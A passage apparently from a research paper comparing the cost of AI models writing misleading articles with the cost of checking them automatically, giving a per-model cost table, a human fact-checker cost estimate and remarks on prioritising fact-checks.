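A tester could use the separate scores to match articles on difficulty before comparing levels of harm. The ratings describe how an article appears before anyone checks it. GPT-5.2 did most of the rating, and its agreement with two human raters ranged from tentative to reliable by the usual standards for Krippendorff's alpha.

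The researchers then estimated the cost of checking the articles with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and web search. The table gives average costs in US cents for three of the models and for all seven.

| Model that wrote the article | Cost to write | Cost to check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

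The ratio varies mainly because some models write articles very cheaply. Checking an article cost about 15 to 22 cents whichever model wrote it, and web searches made up nearly two-thirds of the average cost. Cheaper searches would therefore narrow the gap more than a cheaper language model would.

Human checking would cost far more. If a fact-checker earned $30 an hour and spent 20 minutes on an article, the check would cost $10, about 690 times the average cost of writing the article. The automated system could not settle every claim, because it searched only public information. Articles with higher scores for verification effort tended to contain more claims that it found too little evidence to settle. For those claims, the operator may pay for the automated check and still need an expert.

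One published fact-check can serve everyone who encounters the same claim. This works well for a health myth that thousands of people share, but less well for scams, because a fraudster can change the company name, the story and the payment details for each victim.

False articles can also take up time that fact-checkers need for other claims. Huang and colleagues found articles that cited real government agencies or institutions but made claims their system could not verify. An editor who always chooses the most alarming and official-looking article could spend a day on one fabrication while several simpler but dangerous claims spread. Editors could instead estimate how many hours each check would take and start with the serious claims they can settle quickly. Dividing the harm score by the verification score would not rank claims reliably, because a score of 4 does not mean twice as much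 harm or effort as a score of 2.
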